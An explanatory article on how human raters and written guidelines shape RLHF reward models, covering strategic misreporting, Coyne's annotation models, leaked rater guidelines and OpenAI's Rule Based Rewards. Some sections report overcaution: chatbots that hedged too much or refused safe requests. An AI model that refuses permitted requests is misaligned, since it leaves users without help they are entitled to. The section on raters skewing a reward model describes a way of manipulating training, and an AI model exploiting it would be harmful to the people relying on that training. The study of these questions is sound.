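# Rating guidelines and the discretion of human raters in AI feedback

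## What raters do and what their judgements stand for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and at that stage it reproduces the patterns in the text, including harmful ones. The company building it then pays people to compare its answers and adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they chose. These people are called raters, annotators or labelers. Many companies give them a guideline, which is a set of written instructions on what makes one answer better than another.

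### From a choice to a chatbot

The method began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave contractors a task description of one or two sentences, showed them pairs of clips a second or two long, and asked which clip was better. Each choice took three to five seconds. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to score with a handwritten formula. But a learning program needs hundreds or thousands of hours of feedback, far more than people can give, so the researchers trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict the contractors' choices and used its predictions as the feedback.

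OpenAI brought the method to chatbots with a system named InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The team hired about 40 contractors and worked in this order:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
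2. For another 33,000 prompts the model produced several answers each, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
3. The team trained a reward model on those comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
4. The chatbot answered some 31,000 further prompts with no rater involved. The reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm shifted the chatbot towards high-scoring ones, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

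Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when the InstructGPT model was over a hundred times smaller. In the last step of training, a reward model based on a few dozen people's choices scored answers that none of those people had read.

Training on preferences is now one stage among several. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers increasingly train models on the results of that check. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a regularly updated textbook, that preferences matter most for tone, style and questions with no right answer. Language models now produce many of the ratings that people once did. Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but the balance between human and machine ratings in their latest models is not public.

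The reward model has to turn choices between answers into a score for each answer. The standard way is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

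In training, the developer applies the formula in reverse, starting from the raters' choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most likely. This means minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across all the comparisons. If a rater picks A in the example, as the model predicted, this penalty is 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is 1.31, and the correction to the gap is nearly three times as strong. A rating that contradicts the model's prediction therefore changes the model more than one that matches it, and someone could use this to influence the model deliberately.

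The standard reward model is trained without information about who made which choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters differ, a model trained this way ranks answers by Borda count, assuming unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. Borda count is a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. Pooled ratings therefore work like votes, and voting theorists have long known that under Borda count a voter can sometimes get a better result by voting insincerely.

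### Strategic misreporting

Strategic misreporting, like insincere voting, means giving a rating other than one's honest judgement, in this case to change how the model behaves. Suppose ten raters repeatedly compare two answers to a question about a tax cut, one balanced and one slanted towards a party's line. Nine of them each choose the balanced answer 60% of the time. The tenth wants the chatbot to favour that party's line on taxation, but honestly finds the slanted answer only a little better and would choose it 60% of the time. With honest ratings, the balanced answer wins 58% of the pooled comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a lead of 0.32. If the tenth rater instead picks the slanted answer every time, the balanced answer's share falls to 54% and its lead to 0.16.

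So one rater in ten has halved the gap by exaggerating. The balanced answer still scores higher, but if the other nine had split 52 to 48, the same exaggeration would have made the slanted answer score higher.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal model of raters who may misreport their preferences. Each rater has a private scoring of possible answers and cares how well the finished chatbot does by that scoring. An honest rater chooses between answers according to this scoring, with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. A strategic rater chooses according to a different scoring, picked for its effect on the chatbot. A training procedure is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting in this way, whatever the others report.

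It is less clear how often raters act strategically. Kleine Buening and colleagues say only that raters might amplify political narratives they favour. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) goes further and treats raters as strategic once they understand how a company combines their ratings, but this is a modelling assumption rather than an observation of paid contractors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic raters alongside inattentive and ideologically motivated ones, which seems a more accurate description of the mix.

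A rater may also have no honest judgement to depart from. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Even sincere and consistent raters can be answering different questions, since one may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rating exaggerated for political reasons may look much like any of these in the data.

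Whether a rater has misreported depends on what the rating was supposed to report. The formal definition doesn't account for this, which matters once a company writes instructions. A rater who likes slanted answers and rates accordingly is honest in the sense of Kleine Buening and colleagues. But if the company had asked which answer was more accurate, the same rating could be a lie.

### Extension, evidence or authority

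Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three things a rating can be. Suppose a rater marks an answer as harmful.

On the extension model, the rater stands in for the chatbot's designers, who lack the time to judge every case. The right rating is the one the designers would have given. If they look at the case and disagree, they have no reason to defer to the rater.

On the evidence model, a rating is a reason to believe something, and designers who ignored it would be reasoning badly. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people would find a joke offensive.

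Under the authority model, the least familiar one, a rating gives the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not their answer is correct. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". A lone contractor doesn't have this authority, but a group might acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by its decisions.

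The table lists Coyne's recommendations for running the rating work, which differ by model. It splits the evidence model by what the evidence is about.

| What a rating is | Choosing raters | Instructing them | Checking them | Combining their ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would; remove those who diverge too far | Ask which answer best fits company policy | Compare with the designers' own ratings, or measure agreement between raters | A single verdict is usually enough |
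| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Ask what is true, given what the rater knows | Measure agreement between raters | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Ask what most people would think | Avoid both tests | Keep the share of raters on each side |
| Authority on the public's behalf | A random, representative sample | Ask what the system should be able to produce | Avoid both tests | Needs an argument about fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

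The checking column shows the difference most clearly. Companies commonly measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same judgement. Ouyang and colleagues found that OpenAI's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If those raters were extending the designers' judgement, much of the remaining 27% is error, and better training should reduce it. But the disagreement is part of the result if they were speaking for a divided public, and training raters to agree would then distort that result. Which reading is right depends on what the company wanted the raters for, and companies seldom say so clearly. Coyne classes OpenAI's 2022 rating process overall as extension and Anthropic's of the same year as evidence, based mainly on how the developers described and justified their choices, but finds elements in both that count against that classification. Coyne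 thinks OpenAI's written instructions would probably have left a rater unsure whether to judge harm by company policy, personal conviction or the community's standards.

Some of the models can be combined. Evidence and authority are compatible in a jury's verdict, which can bind people both because juries tend to get at the truth and because the court drew the jurors at random. Extension and evidence usually conflict because they have different standards, but they are compatible when the designers simply want the chatbot to be accurate, since a rater who extends that wish has to look for the facts.

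Extension and authority, on the other hand, are in Coyne's words "flatly inconsistent". Raters who speak for the public have authority over the designers only if they judge independently of the designers' wishes. Under the extension model, designers pick raters who agree with them, adjust their judgement with worked examples and overrule them when they stray. Each step removes some of the raters' independence, so a company that does all this can't present the outcome as the public's decision.

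One objection is that raters could never have been independent, since the company designs the whole process and the raters answer to it. Coyne replies that governments set up agencies that work at arm's length from them, and even agencies that supervise them. The comparison shows that such independence is possible, but it gives little reason to think that ordinary raters have it. InstructGPT's raters were contractors who had passed a screening test, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the system was aligned to the preferences of a "specific group of people", mostly the raters and the researchers themselves.

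The inconsistency arises only within a single question, so a company can use different models for different questions. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities: extension for a chatbot's style, evidence for medical accuracy, and authority for whether it should take sides in a political controversy. For the partisan rater in the tax example, the choice of model changes what counts as cheating. If the designers want balance and the rating is meant to extend their judgement, a rater who favours the slanted answer is failing to do the job. If the rating is meant as evidence of which answer has its facts right, favouring the slanted one may be false testimony. But if raters are there to exercise authority, the process is meant to collect sincere partisan votes, and only the exaggeration is strategic.

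A detailed guideline tends to push rating towards extension, because it conveys the designers' judgement to raters who have never met them and gives the company a written standard for calling a rating wrong. It is less certain that raters follow the guideline. Lambert lists it as an open question in the field whether professional raters apply the instructions or their own values. Outsiders can rarely check, because people outside the company normally never see the detailed instructions, as Lambert notes in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*.

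Suppose the guideline for political questions tells raters to prefer the answer that gives the main arguments on each side and endorses neither. A rater who wants a slanted chatbot then has much less freedom to choose slanted answers. Without the guideline, such a choice could pass as a difference of taste among the pooled ratings, but now a second person can check it against the guideline and identify it as a mistake. The rater keeps this freedom where the rules conflict or don't cover a comparison. Guidelines may therefore reduce the scope for strategic misreporting, by an amount that depends on how many comparisons the rules settle.

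The second possibility is that guidelines shift influence to the people who write them, at the company or its contractors. These people chose balance over, say, following the weight of expert opinion, and decided which arguments count as the main ones. A guideline writer with a political aim can change a sentence and tilt every comparison it covers, even if every rater reports honestly, whereas a rater with the same aim can tilt only one comparison at a time, against the choices of everyone else in the pool. The two possibilities are compatible, and the second may even follow from the first, because the more faithfully raters apply a rule, the more the outcome depends on whoever wrote it.

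## What rating guidelines tell raters to do

In March and April 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how they had collected ratings. OpenAI gave raters a written standard and preferred candidates who already agreed with its researchers. Anthropic mostly let raters decide what a good answer was.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's raters held open-ended conversations with a chatbot and asked it for help with any text-based task. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task they tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let raters interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", because they weren't trying to define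 either term. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into rules. They also hoped that many varied judgements would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

Anthropic chose its regular raters without looking at their ratings. It recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, two online marketplaces for freelance work. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers read the conversations of the most prolific raters and kept those who wrote in a sophisticated and varied way, guessing that people who write well also judge well.

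To test candidate raters' judgement, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked them to flag sensitive text and rank answers, and looked for roughly 75% agreement with the researchers' own ratings. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers treated the cutoffs as flexible and used their own judgement to make the final selection.

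| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the pool | About 30 regular raters, plus others who mainly tried to provoke harmful replies; roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data | About 40 raters |
| Basis of selection | Spot checks of the raters' writing | Agreement with researchers, quality of written replies, range of topics |
| Order of priority | None between helpfulness and harmlessness, which raters judged in separate tasks | Helpfulness first in training; truthfulness and harmlessness first in final evaluations |
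| Agreement | About 63% between raters and researchers | 72.6% among training raters; 77.3% among a second group that took no screening test |
| Hard cases | Discussion with regular raters on Slack, a messaging service | Answers from researchers in a shared chat room |

Bai and colleagues call the 63% agreement between Anthropic's raters and researchers poor compared with OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI measured how often raters agreed with one another. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 63% is closer to chance than to full agreement.

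There is little evidence that OpenAI's screening and guideline produced the higher number. The group that took no screening test agreed more often than the group that passed one. The tasks also differed. When Anthropic had raters review one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the replies were harder to choose between. Separating these causes would require an experiment that changes only the instructions.

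Anthropic's largest reward model learned from the raters' choices, but it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Some of the raters' disagreements with the researchers were therefore probably noise, which tends to cancel out when a model learns from many thousands of choices.

Anthropic set no order of priority between helpfulness and harmlessness, and raters couldn't weigh one against the other because each task covered only one. The two qualities conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of choice did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Anthropic therefore trained on a mixture of both, and the proportions affected how the reward model balanced them. A rater who thought the chatbot should be more cautious had no direct way to say how much helpfulness it should give up.

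OpenAI gave raters different priorities for training and for the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues write that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, and they put those first in the final evaluations. In training they put helpfulness first, because the alternative required difficult decisions about when a chatbot should refuse, which they left for later work. The same rater, comparing the same two answers, could therefore have to prefer one in training and the other in evaluation.

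Both companies guided their raters, but OpenAI did so more extensively. Anthropic's raters saw basic instructions in a pop-up window and could open a longer page with advice and examples. The researchers also told them that "lying isn't helpful". OpenAI wrote down more of its standard and, before rating began, tried to screen out people who judged differently.

### The parts of a guideline

A full guideline usually contains definitions, criteria, an order of priority, a rule for ties, worked examples, and instructions to skip some cases or pass them on.

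A definition settles what a word means, so that raters don't each decide for themselves. OpenAI defined "helpful" to include writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. Under that definition, a rater who sees length as a sign of effort can no longer prefer an answer just because it is longer.

Some definitions leave the decision to the rater. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023), a short guideline that draws partly on OpenAI's, told raters that "helpful" meant whichever answer they personally found more useful. A rater can break this rule only by knowingly choosing an answer they didn't find more useful.

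Criteria limit the reasons a rater may use, and narrow criteria limit them more. Early in the InstructGPT project, OpenAI asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the answer. OpenAI replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions that raters could answer from the text alone, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. A rubric takes this further by having raters score each criterion separately.

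An order of priority settles what happens when criteria conflict. In OpenAI's final evaluations, raters were to favour the more truthful and harmless answer in most cases. The more helpful answer could win only if it met three conditions:

1. It was much more helpful than the other answer.
2. It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task didn't seem to belong to a high-stakes domain, such as medical or legal advice, therapy or loan applications.

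Under this rule, raters can't decide which quality matters most, but they still decide what counts as "much" and "slightly". OpenAI gave raters less discretion in a separate guideline for rating how models continue offensive text. If all the continuations were plausible, raters had to rank less toxic ones higher, even when they were a little less plausible.

Other researchers deliberately let raters decide how to weigh different qualities. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared pairs of long reports that AI systems had written in answer to a query. They had to read both reports in full and choose the one that better met the request as a whole. The researchers set no fixed weights because they wanted the data to show how people trade one quality against another. They required each rater to write down the main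 reason for each choice, but used these reasons only to check the quality of the raters' work.

Rules for ties determine whether raters without a clear preference must still contribute one to the data. OpenAI encouraged raters to mark ties when two answers seemed about equally good, and dropped tied pairs when training the reward model. Anthropic told raters to use the buttons near the middle of the scale when two replies were equally good or bad, and left out every comparison marked at the weakest strength. Lambert's scale ran from 1 to 8 with no midpoint, so a rater who saw a tie still had to favor one side by picking 4 or 5.

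Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a forced choice may not reflect any preference, and there is some evidence that weak preferences are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers from chatbots that use stored information about a person, and picked the one they would rather receive. The instructions didn't present more personal answers as better. When participants repeated 75 of the comparisons in a second session, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers used only the strong preferences to test models. A tie option would keep some of the unstable choices out of training, but it would also let raters who dislike the better answer exclude the pair by calling it a tie.

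Worked examples can settle comparisons that a general rule leaves open. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic called a reply that quoted an exact fare terrible, because the chatbot had no access to fares and must have made it up. A better reply admitted that the chatbot couldn't look up fares, suggested a search engine and estimated the price at a few hundred dollars. A third reply said only that the chatbot couldn't search the internet and so couldn't help. Anthropic called it good but less helpful than the one with the estimate. A rater who had read only that lying isn't helpful might have ranked the two honest replies in either order.

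Raters don't always follow the examples. In its longer instructions, Anthropic warned raters that the chatbot often invented web addresses and asked them to treat links with great suspicion. Yet Bai and colleagues found that raters often preferred replies containing links that didn't work. One likely reason is that checking takes time, and Mechanical Turk raters, who supplied about 80% of the data, were paid by the task, which rewarded quick work.

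Raters who are told to skip certain cases don't have to guess at them. OpenAI told raters to skip prompts whose meaning was very unclear and, generally, those that needed expertise they lacked. Lambert suggested some light research on unfamiliar subjects but also allowed skipping. Raters must still judge when to skip, and a rater who overestimates their own knowledge will rate cases that a more modest colleague would skip. Escalation goes further than skipping because it moves the decision to someone else.

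A single instruction to raters can affect how the finished chatbot behaves. OpenAI told raters to reward answers that expressed uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. The raters may have applied the instruction correctly each time, in which case the fault was in how the researchers wrote it.

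Raters can also find a guideline clear and still apply it differently. In a voluntary survey by OpenAI, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. Yet OpenAI's raters often disagreed with one another.

### What leaked guidelines contain

Most of what outsiders know about the guidelines for commercial chatbots comes from leaks. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports on instruction guides and internal messages from a project in which OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers to real users. A rater reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several possible answers.

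The second stage, a written summary of the request, is a small but effective control. Raters can reach different verdicts because they understood the request differently, and the summary lets a reviewer check for this. It also makes it harder for a rater to pick a favourite answer first and then interpret the request to suit it.

One of the Project Lily guides defines an excellent answer as one that understands the user's intent, gives accurate help, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". OpenAI also wants the raters to make ChatGPT less likely to flatter users and agree with them, and to stop it from presenting itself as human. Warmth can conflict with the aim of reducing flattery. If a user describes a business plan with an obvious flaw, one answer might praise the user's ambition before raising the problem, while another raises it immediately. The first answer is warmer but may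 also be more flattering, and the word "appropriately" leaves the rater to decide when warmth becomes flattery.

The guides require raters to escalate tasks that raise possible safety concerns or contain personal information, rather than decide these cases themselves. OpenAI removes usernames and runs conversations through a filter for personal details before raters see them, but it acknowledges that some details get through.

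A longer set of rules came to light in July 2025, when Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) reported that anyone with the link could open 83 pages of safety guidelines belonging to Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to rate and write chatbot answers. Its clients include OpenAI and Google. Surge took the document down after Inc. got in touch, and said that the text was several years old and "purely for our internal research". The document carried an update date of July 2024, and Inc. describes it as guidance for contract workers who train chatbots on sensitive topics. It is an example of the detailed rules a rating company may write, but it doesn't establish that any particular chatbot learned from them.

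Surge defined many of its limits with pairs of similar requests. Under its guidelines, a chatbot should refuse to explain how to break into an office building, but if a user asks how people do this, it may say in general terms that they avoid security and look for unsecured entrances. It must not give instructions for making a 3D-printed gun, though it may describe how manufacturers make guns. It should refuse to write an essay claiming that gay people all push an agenda, but it may tell an inoffensive joke about gay people.

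Pairs like these limit discretion more than a ban on "dangerous" answers would. Raters have to accept the general description of burglary and reject the step-by-step instructions, even if they would draw the line elsewhere. They still have to decide which example a new request resembles. Thomas le Bonniec, a researcher on digital labour at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that raters are in a difficult position because they must work out whether a user is curious or has dangerous intentions. Futurism, reporting on the same document, pointed out that even "illegal" is vague because laws differ between countries.

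Surge also told raters that most of the changes in the document allowed chatbots to do more than before, and that if they marked an answer unsafe but personally thought it was fine, they were probably misreading the rules or "overthinking it". Raters could therefore use their own opinions to check whether they were being too strict. Inc. quotes no similar advice for raters who marked an answer safe but personally thought it was dangerous.

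Guidelines can even control where raters look for facts. *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*, from the legal-research site beSpacific, quotes a Business Insider report on another Surge document, which listed websites for raters working on Anthropic's models. The approved sites included those of the Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the financial research firm Morningstar. A list like this limits raters' choices before they begin comparing, because it determines which sources they can treat as authoritative. Anthropic said that an outside vendor had made the document without its knowledge or involvement, so a contractor may write guidelines that the AI company has never seen.

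### One medical question under three kinds of instruction

Suppose a user writes: "I'm taking paracetamol for a bad back and it isn't enough. Can I take ibuprofen as well?" A rater sees two answers.

Answer A explains that most adults can take the two together at normal doses, suggests taking the ibuprofen with food, and warns people with stomach ulcers to avoid it. This is sound advice for most people, but it omits a warning for anyone on blood thinners.

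Answer B says that the chatbot can't give medical advice and that the user should ask a doctor or pharmacist.

Suppose the company gives raters no instruction and asks only which answer is better. One rater chooses A because it deals with the problem, while another chooses B because a chatbot can't examine anyone. A third votes based on strong views about whether technology companies should give medical advice at all. The company has no basis for calling any of them wrong. If six raters in ten choose A, the Bradley–Terry formula scores A 0.41 higher than B.

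The company now names three qualities, helpful, truthful and harmless, but doesn't define or rank them. The third rater can't openly appeal to a general view about technology companies and has to find a reason that fits one of the three words, which is easy to do. A is more helpful, B is safer in one respect, and both are truthful unless the missing warning makes A misleading. Someone who prefers A can also argue that B is more harmful, because a user in pain who gets no information may guess at a dose. The criteria have changed how raters must justify a choice, but raters can still defend either choice, so this is an open case, meaning one that the guideline doesn't settle.

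OpenAI's order of priority for final evaluations is a detailed rule. The rater starts from the presumption that the more truthful and harmless answer wins. Suppose the rater judges that to be B, because A lacks a warning. A can still win if it is much more helpful and only slightly less harmless, and if the question is not in a high-stakes domain. A meets the first condition, and the rater may well decide that it meets the second, but medical advice is a high-stakes domain, so the rater should choose B.

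At this point raters have to give the same verdict whether or not they would accept a small risk in exchange for a useful answer. But the verdict depends heavily on the order the guideline writer chose. When OpenAI collected ratings for training, helpfulness came first, and under that order the same rater with the same beliefs about both answers should choose A.

OpenAI's rule still depends on the rater's opinion about harm. A rater who thinks B is the more dangerous answer doesn't apply the three conditions, because they judge A to be both more helpful and less harmful. A flat prohibition removes the need for that opinion. In the Surge document, medical advice was "always prohibited", and the correct response was a disclaimer much like answer B. If a company gave raters that rule for this comparison, they would only have to recognise a request for medical advice, without weighing the missing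 warning or imagining what the user might do next.

A pharmacist who knows that A is sound for most adults would have to choose B too. Under what Coyne calls the evidence model, this wastes the knowledge that makes a pharmacist worth hiring. If raters are instead meant to extend the designers' judgement, the pharmacist has done the job correctly, even though the designers may know less about ibuprofen.

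The rule also changes how strongly the reward model favors one answer over the other. With no instruction, a 60–40 split gave A a modest lead of 0.41. If 19 raters in 20 follow the prohibition, B leads by 2.94, which is about seven times as large and in the opposite direction. The raters may still be as divided about the two answers as before, but that division no longer appears in the data, and the near-unanimous result mostly reflects a decision by whoever wrote the rule.

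Raters still have some discretion in borderline cases. Suppose the user had asked how paracetamol and ibuprofen interact, without mentioning a bad back. One rater might apply the distinction Surge drew for break-ins and treat this as a request for general information, which a chatbot may answer. Another might take "always" literally and prefer the disclaimer. Neither has clearly broken the rule, so the rater's own view again decides the comparison.

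## Breaking a guideline into separate checks

To decide which of two answers is better, a rater has to notice the good and bad points of each and then weigh them. A rubric separates these two tasks. The rater answers narrow questions, such as whether an answer contains an apology, and a fixed formula turns the replies into a score. Whoever set the formula, rather than the rater, decides how much an apology matters. Many of the questions are also simple enough for an LLM grader, a language model that applies a guideline or rubric in place of a human rater.

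### Sparrow's rules

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind tried this with Sparrow, a chatbot that answered factual questions and could cite web pages. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided the goals of being helpful, correct and harmless into 23 short rules. One rule forbade threatening statements, and another forbade financial advice but allowed general answers about investment.

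Raters had two kinds of task. In one, they chose the best of several replies, much as raters did at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and reported whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model on the choices and another on the reports. When they trained Sparrow, they rewarded each reply with its preference score plus its average score across the rules, and added some automatic rewards for valid and concise text.

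The narrow questions made raters more consistent. Glaese and colleagues had pairs of raters judge the same conversations against the specific harm rules and against one general rule forbidding harmful statements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.53 on whether Sparrow had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule.

The specific rules also failed to cover harms that appeared in at least 19 of 566 conversations where raters tried to provoke harm of any kind. These harms included a new type of misinformation, and a rater limited to the specific rules would have had no way to record them.

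Sparrow also remained easy to push into giving medical and legal advice, possibly because many of the raters who chose between replies had never worked with the rules and may have unknowingly rewarded replies that broke them.

Separate verdicts let the company change how much each rule counts without collecting new ratings, whereas an overall choice between two answers already reflects the rater's own weighting of the rules.

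### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

OpenAI kept the narrow questions but gave them to an LLM grader. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that raters with imprecise instructions may rely on their own assumptions. In one experiment, some raters ranking answers to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting such a pattern often means paying for new ratings.

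The method has six steps:

1. **Policy.** The researchers started from a policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigned each kind of request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a gentle refusal that acknowledges the user's feelings, or full help.
2. **Propositions.** They broke the policy down into 21 yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language".
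3. **Ranking rules.** For each type of response, they specified which statements should be true of an ideal answer and which made an answer worse. Encouraging the user to seek professional help, for example, was a fault in a brief refusal but a requirement in a gentle one.
4. **Grading.** An LLM grader read the request and the answer and estimated the probability that each statement was true.
5. **Weights.** A model wrote sets of four answers to thousands of requests, typically an ideal one, some flawed ones and an unacceptable one. A program then searched for weights that would put each set in the order the ranking rules required. This took a couple of minutes on a laptop.
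6. **Training.** The chatbot learned from the weighted verdicts and an ordinary reward model together.

The last step uses this formula:

Total reward = reward-model score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is the grader's probability for statement i, and wᵢ is its weight. OpenAI also included probabilities for whole categories of answer, such as "ideal". The reward model had learned only from helpfulness ratings on harmless requests, so it had no training in when to refuse.

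Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away, and the policy calls for a brief refusal. Three propositions about the response could have these invented weights: 2 for refusing, −1.5 for judgmental language and −3 for forbidden content.

| Answer | Reward-model score | Refuses | Judgmental | Forbidden content | Weighted sum | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
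| A: "I'm sorry, but I can't help you rob your neighbour." | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.85 | 2.35 |
| B: A refusal with a lecture on honesty | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| C: Instructions for getting in | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

For answer A, the weighted sum is 2 × 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.0 = 1.85. The reward model alone would have ranked the burglary instructions first, but with the rules added they rank last and the short refusal ranks first. When fitting the weights, OpenAI's program penalised any pair in which the better answer led by less than 1. Both gaps here are larger than 1, so the program would not change these weights.

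Mu and colleagues compared a chatbot trained this way with one trained on safety ratings from people who had labelled similar prompts for several months. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The F1 score in the table combines the two percentages and falls sharply if either is low.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
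|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The chatbot trained on human safety ratings was the safest of the three, and its F1 score was lower only because it refused about 15% of safe requests. Rule Based Rewards beat helpfulness training alone by a margin small enough to be chance. The judges also knew the policy extremely well, so the scores measure how closely each chatbot followed the policy, not whether the policy was good.

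The comparison with human ratings also depended on how OpenAI had instructed its raters. The first chatbot trained on their ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation. The researchers had asked raters to collect varied answers, but hadn't specified how many safe requests should include a needless refusal as a bad example. Only a third did, so the reward model didn't learn to score such refusals low enough. The researchers had to add more refusals by hand to make a fair comparison.

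Rule Based Rewards needed much less human labelling. The researchers labelled 518 answers themselves and used them to test and improve the grader's instructions. A medium-sized chatbot trained on human safety ratings for the same number of answers scored 81.5 on an automated version of the test, against 94.1 for one trained with Rule Based Rewards. Different people labelled the two sets, so this comparison is rough.

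The method also depends on a capable grader. The smallest model that OpenAI tried matched the researchers' labels 43.8% of the time on average, worse than a coin toss. The largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, matched them 93.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 99.6% for threatening language, 91% for judgmental language and 83% for whether an answer fully met the request.

### Who writes the criteria

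OpenAI applied the same propositions to every request of a given type. Since 2025, many researchers have instead trained models with a separate rubric for each prompt, which lets them reward specific content, such as naming the right drug. Experts, language models or both may write these rubrics.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, which sells training data, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. The models worked from a reference answer, which stood in for expert guidance. The researchers then trained chatbots on different rubrics and tested them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Chatbots trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, and those trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9%. The score was 32.0% when the models wrote the rubrics without reference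 answers. In this experiment, model-written criteria worked about as well as human-written ones when the model had a good answer to work from.

Meta combined the two approaches in *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). It hired expert contractors through Surge AI to write prompts that gave a chatbot several instructions at once, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria for checking the answer. Meta then trained a model on thousands of these rubrics to write new ones. On prompts the model hadn't seen, its criteria matched the contractors' with an F1 of 0.790, up from 0.639 before training. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses one of the contractors' criteria or adds one they didn't write. Meta used the model's rubrics to train its chatbot, so the contractors' ideas of what to check affected many prompts for which they had written no rubric.

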